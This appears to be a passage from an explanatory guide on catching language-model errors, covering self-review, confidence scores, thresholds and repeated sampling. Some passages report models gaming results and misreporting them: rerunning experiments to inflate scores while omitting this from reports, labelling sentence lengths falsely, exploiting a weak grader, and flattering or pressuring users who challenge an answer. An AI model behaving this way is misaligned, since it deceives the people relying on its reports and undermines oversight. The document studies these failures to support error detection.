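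A penalty for wrong answers can only discourage answers in which the model has low confidence. If the model assigns a wrong answer a 95% chance of being right, it should still answer when the confidence threshold t is 90%. Even with a search tool, guessing still improves the model's expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful. The scoring also treats all errors as equally bad and doesn't account for questions whose meaning depends on something the user left out. In the paper's example, someone asks about phones and gets an answer about cellphones when they meant landlines.

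### Asking the model to check its answer

If a model got a birthday wrong because the date was missing from its training text, the date is still missing when a user asks the model to review its answer. A mistaken assumption can also survive a review. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models for the research group Epoch AI. Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. That conclusion would have seemed reasonable in a review that also assumed the limit was high enough.

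Models miss some errors because they lack the relevant knowledge, but they also fail to correct errors they are able to recognize. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two causes by placing the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in text presented as the model's own earlier output, which the model can then continue. If a model corrects the error only in the user's message, it has the necessary knowledge but did not use it in the other case.

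Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as:

1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own) / (success rate when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 60% of cases when the error is the user's, but only 21% when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 1 − 21/60 = 65%. The average for 14 open-source models was 64.5%. Two commercial models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

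A user who presents a model's answer as someone else's may still miss most of its mistakes. Tsui planted most of the errors in these results, and the models did much worse on errors they had made themselves. When Tsui presented those errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. Planted errors can therefore make self-review look far more effective than it is, because many of them are mistakes the model would not have made.

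Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. These mostly show finished, correct answers. In the ordinary collections Tsui examined, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) instead looks for the cause in how an error's influence carries forward from one step of the model's calculation to the next. Both explanations could be true, since training determines how strongly a model relies on what it has already written.

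#### Overconfidence in its own answers

A model can also report more confidence in an answer just because the answer appears as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, along with one of the four possible answers, placed either in the model's reply or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways, and average confidence was higher on all three when the answer appeared in the model's reply.

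| How the researchers measured confidence | Average increase, six open models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability the model gave to the word "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| A percentage stated by the model | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

In the multiple-choice test, only one of the four answers to each question can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the user's, the average total was about 135% to 243%, depending on the method. When they appeared as the model's own, it was about 198% to 315%. The researchers presented every option as the model's own answer, including ones it would not have chosen, so the result shows the effect of where the answer appears in the conversation. The same pattern held for mathematics problems and for questions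 with no list of options.

The researchers recommend presenting the model's answer as part of the user's message before asking for a confidence score. This reduced the average calibration error on the multiple-choice questions by 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on the method. It may help less with finding mistakes, because lowering confidence in right and wrong answers alike improves calibration without making the two easier to tell apart. The study found no clear overall difference between the effects on right and wrong answers. However, one group of wrong answers received almost no confidence when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own, so the change should help detect those mistakes.

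Models can also be biased towards their own output when they compare it with someone else's, a tendency called self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. The human's work may well be better, since Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A model asked to choose between its own draft and an employee's may therefore recommend its own even when the employee's is better.

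### Challenging the model

Users who doubt an answer often ask the model to justify it. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh reports that researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied what happened when management consultants did this. The 72 consultants, from Boston Consulting Group, used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified how GPT-4 defended its answers.

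When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant kept pushing, it apologized, flattered the consultant and promised greater effort, but kept the same conclusion. In response to further questions, it gave a wider mix of arguments, including claims about its own credibility. In one reply it apologized for "the confusion", then pointed out that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

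Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants. Walsh describes 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so they may be part of that larger group.

The education writer Stephen Downes criticizes the study for using a model from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. A business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor, and not necessarily be wrong. The second objection is serious because if nobody can say which brand was the right choice, a firm defense of one brand is not clearly a failure. The log is good evidence of how GPT-4 replied to challenges, but not of how often those replies led people to accept a wrong answer, or of how newer models behave.

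A model's defense of its answer helps detect errors only if the model defends right answers much more often than wrong ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a user responds to each answer with "Are you sure?" The model defends 90% of its right answers (855) and 80% of its wrong ones (40). A defended answer then has a 4.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% before the challenge. The user has learned very little, but may feel much more certain after reading a page of supporting statistics.

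A retraction can be just as uninformative. In the same example, the model withdraws 10 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so about nine in ten retractions withdraw a correct answer. Models tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy, and a user who sounds doubtful can trigger this. Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat, which avoids both problems.

### When models do correct themselves

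Self-review works better when the model can do something during the review that it did not do the first time. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word in chunks, such as "EEP", instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. This worked because the question contained all the information needed to answer it, but reasoning could not have supplied a missing fact such as Adam Kalai's birthday.

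Adding a single word can be enough to start a correction. When Tsui added "Wait" after the models' wrong answers and let them continue, the blind spot shrank by an average of 89.3%, without further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Training on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. The data used to train reasoning models already contains many such corrections. A typical example contains 30 of these correction words in one large collection and 170 in another. The 64.5% average comes from models without this training, so it is a poor guide to current reasoning models.

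Self-review is worth trying on arithmetic, logic and instructions that the model can compare with its answer. For example, a refund assistant that has the current policy in front of it can recalculate a refund and may find that it left out a fee. But if it has only last year's policy, it can repeat the calculation correctly and get the same wrong refund.

### Training a model to report its failures

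A model's working sometimes shows a problem that its final answer leaves out. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of AI chip time each to invent a better way of training models. Both struggled, and both repeated nearly identical training runs. This made a useless method more likely to look good by chance, as when someone takes a test several times and reports only the best score.

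The transcripts show that both models recognized that their reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the results, and Sol's report did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, someone reading only the reports would have had little chance of finding the problem.

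OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to disclose its mistakes in a separate report, called a confession. After the model answers, the system asks it to list the instructions that the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A second model scores the report only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model doesn't lose any of that reward by admitting a failure.

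In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), four OpenAI researchers compare confession training to an "anonymous tip line" where a model can report its own bad behavior, collect a reward for doing so and still keep what it gained from that behavior. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this training 25% of the time and trained the model on ordinary tasks the rest of the time.

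In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which made the letter appear to meet the requirement. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not followed this instruction and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just failures, so it does not mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its failures. The model would have confessed to 90% of its failures if it broke instructions in 44% of cases, but to only half if it broke them in 8.8%.

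The researchers also tested training that rewards cheating. They used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak scorer, and its answers got worse while their scores improved. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account is usually easier to produce than a false one coherent enough to convince the scorer.

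When the model failed to confess, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confessions are therefore best suited to catching violated instructions and hidden shortcuts, such as the reruns in Epoch AI's test. They offer much less protection against errors the model has no evidence of, such as a wrong fare or a misread scan. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says it trained the model on relatively little data.

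## Testing whether a model's confidence score can be used

A confidence score is easy to collect, and a company could use it to decide which answers to send to a person for review. How reliably this works depends on the model and the task. Some scores rank right answers well above wrong ones and others barely separate them, so anyone who plans to rely on a score should first test it on the task they will use it for.

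### Where scores come from

The simplest score is the confidence a model states when asked, which anyone who can prompt the model can obtain. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to give a number from 0 to 100 with each answer to a multiple-choice question. Their prompt explained that 100 meant complete certainty and 25 meant a random guess among four options. They caution that the numbers may partly reflect the prompt's wording. A test should therefore use the finished system's exact prompt.

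Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities, but many companies that sell access to their models don't provide them. Xie and colleagues calculated scores from token probabilities for five open models. Averaged over seven tasks, the scores' AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 across models, and their calibration error ranged from 11 to 26 percentage points.

These scores also bunched near 0 and 1, so changing a threshold had little effect. Xie and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to only 31%. After further training on example answers, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so the threshold could be used to control how often the model searched.

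A third option is to train a probe, a small program that predicts whether an answer is right from the numbers the model computes internally while producing it. This requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong and access to the model's internals. The model's developer has that access, as does anyone running an open-weight model. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually has to rely on stated confidence or on agreement among repeated answers.

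### The procedure

The same test works for any of these scores:

1. Collect outputs from the real task, in the mix in which cases normally arrive, and establish the ground truth for each.
2. Record the confidence score for each output, using the same model version, prompt and settings as the finished system.
3. Measure calibration and discrimination.
4. Calculate coverage and selective accuracy at each possible threshold, and plot one against the other.
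5. Choose a threshold, then check it on a second sample that played no part in the choice.

The first step usually takes the most work, because someone has to establish the right answer even for outputs that look fine. The people doing this should not see the confidence scores, since a score of 99 could make them less critical.

The second sample is necessary because a threshold can look good by luck. If an engineer tries 100 thresholds on the same answers, the best result is probably partly due to chance, and the error rate will tend to be higher on new cases.

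The sample also has to be large enough. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sets a maximum error rate for the answers a system gives. For each threshold, the method calculates an upper bound on the true error rate from the number of errors in the sample. It then picks the threshold that keeps the most answers while the bound stays below the maximum.

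Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the answers above its threshold are wrong. The second sample needs at least 59 answers above the threshold, even if none of them are wrong. If it has 300, at most 8 (2.7%) can be wrong. An observed error rate of 5% would not be enough, because the true rate could easily be higher.

### A worked example

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested flagship models from six AI companies on 41 finance and insurance questions. Each model searched a folder of documents, answered the question and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. In the "clean" version, the folder contained only the documents needed for the answer. In the "buried" version, it also contained irrelevant ones. Each model attempted every question three times in each version, for 123 attempts per version.

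Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max got 32 of its 123 answers wrong in the buried version. It was well calibrated on answers with a confidence of 90 or more, which had an average confidence of 94 and were right 93% of the time. It was overconfident on answers with a confidence in the 80s, which were right only 58% of the time. If answers in the same confidence band count as ties, the AUROC is about 0.85.

Suppose an undetected error costs $50, sending a case to a person costs $5, and the person catches every error.

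| Threshold | Answers kept | Coverage | Wrong answers kept | Selective accuracy | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 123 | 100% | 32 | 74.0% | $1,600 |
| 60 | 113 | 91.9% | 22 | 80.5% | $1,150 |
| 80 | 100 | 81.3% | 15 | 85.0% | $865 |
| 90 | 76 | 61.8% | 5 | 93.4% | $485 |
| Everything goes to a person | 0 | 0% | 0 | – | $615 |

A threshold of 90 is the cheapest option. It sends 47 cases to a person, including 27 of the 32 errors. The other five errors have a confidence of 90 or more, so they go through unchecked, along with 71 correct answers.

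The choice depends on the cost of an undetected error. If an error costs less than $12, a threshold of 90 sends too many correct answers to a person, and a lower threshold is cheaper. If it costs more than $76, even five undetected errors cost too much, and the company should have a person handle every case.

The sample is also too small to show whether the threshold of 90 is worth using. At these prices, keeping the answers above 90 pays off only if fewer than 10% of them are wrong. The observed rate is 5 out of 76, or 6.6%, but the 95% upper bound is about 13%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the bound assumes independent answers but the model answered each question three times. A company would need to repeat the test on a larger set of new questions before relying on this threshold.

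OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol made fewer errors on the same questions, but its confidence was much less useful.

| Buried version, threshold of 90 | Qwen3.8-Max | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error rate | 26.0% | 21.1% |
| Cases sent to a person | 47 | 5 |
| Wrong answers kept | 5 | 22 |
| Detection rate | 84% | 15% |
| Residual error rate | 4.1% | 17.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of 90 or more to 118 of its 123 answers, and 22 of those were wrong. Its AUROC, calculated in the same way, is about 0.57, not much better than chance. At the prices above, using it with this threshold would cost $1,125, nearly twice as much as having a person handle everything.

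Qwen3.8-Max does better partly because more of its cases go to a person. But if the company sent another 42 randomly chosen GPT-5.6-sol answers to a person, about 14 of the 76 left would still be wrong, compared with five for Qwen3.8-Max. A higher threshold might help GPT-5.6-sol somewhat, but this can't be checked from the published results, which group all scores from 90 to 100 together.

### Confident errors and grading errors

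Across all six models, 120 of the 167 wrong answers in the buried version had a confidence score of 80 or more. (This leaves out 14 wrong answers that had no confidence score.) Flagging answers with a score below 80 would therefore have caught only 28% of the errors.

Low confidence scores were still informative. According to Sánchez's counts, 47 of the 64 answers scored below 80 were wrong (73%), compared with 120 of the 659 scored at 80 or above (18%). Checking the answers below 80 would be a good use of a reviewer's time, but it would miss most of the errors.

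Some of these supposed errors were probably correct answers. The grading program could reject an answer for writing a date in a different format, or for giving "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Two of the 41 questions were also defective. When an automated system regraded the answers, the share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more fell from 72% to about half. A human reviewer checked a sample of 34 answers that the regrading had changed from wrong to right, and disagreed with 4 of the changes.

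Grading mistakes of this kind make a confidence score look worse than it is. Correct answers tend to have high confidence, so a correct answer marked wrong usually shows up as a confident error. Before settling on a threshold, a team should recheck the answers marked wrong above the proposed value. In the example above, if two of Qwen3.8-Max's five confident errors turned out to be correct, the error rate above the threshold would fall from 6.6% to 3.9%. The team should also recheck a sample of the answers marked right, because checking only the apparent errors can make the system look better than it is.

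### Radiology: accuracy and confidence give different rankings

RadLE 2.0, a 2026 test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Each model gave a diagnosis with a confidence score from 0 to 4, or answered "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

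Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, close to that of the radiologists. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score of any model, with 758 out of a possible 2,000 points, compared with 988.7 for the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on a third measure, which combines the reliability of a model's answers, the share of cases it handles alone and how well it hands uncertain cases to a specialist.

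The rankings can differ because the confidence-weighted score penalizes wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests in general. The CRASH Lab found that several models would have done much better if they had declined to answer more often. Many open-weight and specialized medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

Accuracy has improved quickly. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% of cases right on the first version of the test, compared with 45% for radiology trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. A hospital that chose a model on accuracy alone could end up with one that gives its doctors less warning when it is wrong.

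A hospital still needs its own test, because the confidence-weighted score weighs gains and losses equally. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, which is too low if a missed tumor does far more harm than an unnecessary referral.

### Evidence that some models judge their confidence well

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026 by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, reports more favorable results. It tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions in four categories: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that were almost impossible to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

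The comparison used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong answer scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Guessing at random among four options and always reporting 25% confidence gives an average score of 0.1875.

| | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error |
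|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 6.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 8.6 points |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 5.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 34.4 points |

Two models narrowly beat the human tester on the Brier score. The difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same model, and there was only one tester, so it is fairer to call this a tie. The tester had the smallest calibration error, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy, which helped offset the models' larger calibration errors.

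Not every model is overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. A company that took its confidence scores literally would send too many correct answers to people for review. The company can avoid this by choosing its threshold from measured results. For example, it can keep answers with a stated confidence of 70 if they turn out to be right often enough.

Results also varied a lot between models. Five of the 15 had a worse Brier score than they would have got by guessing at random and reporting their true chance of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst despite being one of the newest Google models tested, so a team that upgrades its model should repeat the test. Good results on short multiple-choice questions also may not carry over to a task such as searching a folder of financial documents.

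### Forecasts made before trying

A model can also predict whether it will succeed at a task before starting, which is useful for deciding which tasks to give it. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, published in November 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each problem and then tried to solve them.

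Excluding problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. On average, the model forecast a 62% chance of solving each problem, but it solved only 9, or 10%. Lean, a proof checker, verified the formal versions of its proofs. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that would result from forecasting 50% for every problem.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|
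| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts ranked the problems (AUROC 0.714) much better than they estimated the probability of solving them. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) with a forecast of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70 (7%). Starting with the highest forecasts would help a mathematician with limited computing time, though most attempts would probably still fail.

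The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.52 to 0.91, and the true range is probably wider because some of the solved problems were closely related. The model also selected the problems itself and left out any it predicted it would probably fail to solve, so its forecasts might separate successes from failures better or worse on a broader set.

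A model's confidence in a finished answer can differ from its forecast before the attempt, because the attempt produces new evidence. The model's forecasts, at 62% confidence, were badly wrong, but its 78 failures were visible by the end rather than presented as proofs. It reported partial progress on 75 of the 87 problems without claiming a solution, and other researchers solved the other 3 of the 78. How often the model claims a solution that is wrong matters more for error detection, and the forecasts do not measure this.

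Two of the excluded problems come closer to an undetected error. The researchers had left out conditions from the original problems, so the model's answers were valid for the problems as written but did not solve the originals. A proof checker cannot catch this, because the proof is correct for the statement it receives.

### Why recalibration does not find more errors

Recalibration can correct a misleading confidence score without making errors easier to find. GPT-5.6-sol's answers in the top confidence band had an average score of 98 but were right only 81% of the time. Replacing every score in that band with 81% would give the 22 wrong answers the same score as the 96 right ones.

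*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a real score with a perfect ranking, which places every right answer above every wrong one. Qwen3.8-Max gave 91 right answers, so a perfect ranking could have kept 76 answers with no errors. The 76 answers kept by the actual ranking included 5 errors. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order would keep the same 76 answers, including those 5 errors.

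Engineers often recalibrate by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. This can change which of two answers has the higher confidence, because each probability also depends on the other options the model considered. But *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) concludes that this rarely happens, and Rabanser and Papernot found in experiments with images and text that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking.

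A better ranking requires new information, such as other features of the case or the answers of several models. A probe may help by supplying such information. Further training can also change the ranking. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on example answers, its average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88 and its calibration error fell from 16 to 3 percentage points. They trained and tested it on the same kinds of task, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds.

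Even a score that ranks answers very well cannot show which answer is right when a customer's message does not say which of two orders it concerns. It can only show that the case is uncertain, and the company then has to ask the customer.

### When the cases change

A confidence threshold can fail because harder questions become more common. Suppose that 2% of the answers to easy questions and 12% of the answers to hard ones are wrong among those that score above the threshold. If 80% of the answers above the threshold are to easy questions, the error rate there is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. If that share falls to 30%, the error rate rises to 9%, even though the model and the threshold have not changed.

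An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Salem and colleagues tested a single threshold on small language models, chosen to keep the error rate below a maximum. When they changed the mix of questions, the error rate for individual groups exceeded that maximum in up to 47% of trials.

The researchers then set separate thresholds for different topics and levels of difficulty. On a set of science questions, this kept two of the three models within the maximum error rate in all 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the same two models either declined every question or went slightly over the maximum. Separate thresholds also require enough marked answers for each group. The researchers excluded groups with fewer than 30 because a sample that small gives too little evidence about the true error rate, even if every answer is correct.

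In other cases, the score no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. A refund assistant that still uses last year's policy may give its answers confidence scores as high as when that policy was current, so raising the threshold will not catch many of the errors.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that analyze satellite images on images with added cloud or motion blur. On clean images, discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence made the remaining predictions more accurate overall. As the images got worse, this benefit fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models, discarding those predictions reduced accuracy. The models' confidence also did not reliably indicate that conditions had changed.

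Sánchez's results suggest a milder effect in language models. The six models gave high-confidence answers less often when irrelevant documents were added to the folder, with the number of answers at a confidence of 90 or more falling from 649 to 564. But the error rate among those answers rose from 11% to 15%. The increase for Claude Fable 5, from 5 errors in 97 answers to 9 in 81, is small enough to be chance, although the rate rose for all six models.

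Some thresholds do carry over to new questions. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of questions with long factual answers and tried them on another. Error rates were worse than on the original collection but stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the strict ones. The thresholds may have still worked because both collections tested factual writing.

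Teams need to repeat the test whenever they change the model, the prompt, the documents or the rules. They also need to repeat it at intervals in between, because customers can start asking different questions without warning. Watching the average confidence is not enough, since it can stay high while accuracy falls. After a change such as a new refund policy, it is safest to send every affected case to a person until the team has confirmed, on a new set of marked answers, that the old threshold still works.

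## Repeating the question and asking a second model

A company that gets no useful confidence score from its model can still ask the model the same question several times, or have a second model check the answer. Neither check needs access to the model's internals. Repetition finds errors that vary from one attempt to the next. A second model can also find errors that the first one makes every time, provided the second doesn't make the same errors.

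### How repetition works

Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. The check has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question k times, in separate conversations.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Measure the agreement, for example as the share of answers in the largest group.
4. Give the majority answer if agreement is high. Otherwise abstain or pass the case to a person.

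Repeating a question can reveal errors because a model that has no good basis for an answer often gives a different one each time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

Grouping is simple when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice options. It is harder with free text, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by having a language model test whether each of two answers implies the other. If both do, they go in the same group. The spread across groups is the semantic entropy:

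Semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a customer asks a model about a cancellation fee, and of ten sampled answers, seven give £55, two give no fee and one gives £25. The semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. Grouping answers by meaning can still go wrong when they differ in detail. In one case, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged a correct one.

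Checking a longer text takes more steps, because two correct biographies of the same person can cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims and had a model write questions for each claim that the claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the original claim.

The method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues warn that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

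### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Repeating a question can be most useful when an answer gives no other sign of being wrong. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the small language model that Apple builds into its devices and lets outside developers use in their apps. These apps typically show users its answers without another system checking them.

The model's stated confidence averaged about 99 out of 100 and had an AUROC of 0.47, so it was useless for finding errors. On factual questions, 68% of its answers were wrong but had a stated confidence of 80 or more. The model also confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions based on a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist.

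The researchers then looked for anything in the answers that could warn a user of a mistake. They measured 15 visible features, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence, in 3,019 short, highly confident answers, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. A program trained on all these features was only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55). The program looked only at style and form, so a reader who knows the subject could still spot some mistakes, but the study did not test human readers.

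Asking the model five times worked much better than any signal from a single answer.

| Signal | AUROC, trivia questions | AUROC, math problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging in the model's reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The researchers turned this into a wrapper, meaning code that runs around the model without changing it. The wrapper samples five answers and abstains when they disagree too much. On 76 false-premise questions, it cut confident made-up answers from 57 (75%) to 2 (3%).

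The price was a large loss of coverage. The study's percentages for 103 ordinary factual questions correspond to these counts:

| | Model alone | With the wrapper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions answered | 103 | 29 |
| Right answers | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers | 59 | 5 |
| Coverage | 100% | 28.2% |
| Selective accuracy | 42.7% | 82.8% |

The wrapper stopped 54 of the 59 wrong answers, a detection rate of 92%, but it also stopped 20 of the 44 right ones, a false alarm rate of 45%. Because it abstained on 72% of ordinary questions, its success with false premises is probably partly due to a general tendency to abstain.

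It also means generating five times as much text, which uses battery power and can slow down the app. Pandey and colleagues suggest running the samples in parallel, or repeating only the questions where an error would matter.

Even ignoring that expense, the wrapper is the cheapest option only for a narrow range of error costs. Suppose passing a question to a person costs $5 and the person always gets it right. If an undetected error costs less than about $7, using the model alone is cheaper. If it costs more than $29, having a person answer everything is cheaper, because 5 of the 29 answers the wrapper lets through are wrong. A more accurate model would make the wrapper useful over a wider range.

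### When every sample repeats the mistake

Repeating the question fails to expose an error when the model is very likely to make the same mistake each time. If a wrong answer has a 20% chance of appearing in each sample, the chance that all five samples repeat it is 0.2^5, or 0.03%. If it has a 95% chance, all five repeat it 77% of the time.

Taking 20 samples would lower that 77% to 36%, but a correct answer with a 95% chance per sample would also be unanimous only 36% of the time. Agreement cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one that the model gives equally often.

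*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared five answers per question from each model on the US law school admission test, where leading models make few mistakes. On the questions they missed, the models typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. Across 1,037 questions, taking a majority vote instead of the first answer corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. They tested semantic entropy on four small models and two sets of questions. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for the repeated ones. It can do worse than chance on repeated errors because the samples always agree on those, while they disagree on some right answers.

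Rewording the question to see whether the answer changes can miss many errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of finance questions, some paraphrased, some translated, and others with irrelevant text added or the options reordered. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had high agreement across versions. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

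Removing the answers with low agreement would still have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The counts imply a detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 7%. A company could reasonably use this check to reduce errors, but not to certify the remaining answers as correct.

High agreement can be an even less reliable sign of correctness on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Some of the agreement came from the model favoring certain option positions, so anyone repeating a multiple-choice question should shuffle the options.

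#### Why voting can lower accuracy

Some systems ask a question several times and always return the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, voting over many samples will almost always choose the wrong answer, which is worse than asking once. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting over 64 samples made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems it tested. Agreement among a few samples did not show which problems voting would hurt.

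Weighting the votes by confidence does not solve this. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven weighting methods with eight models on five sets of questions. None reliably beat a plain majority vote.

#### Better models can leave more stubborn errors

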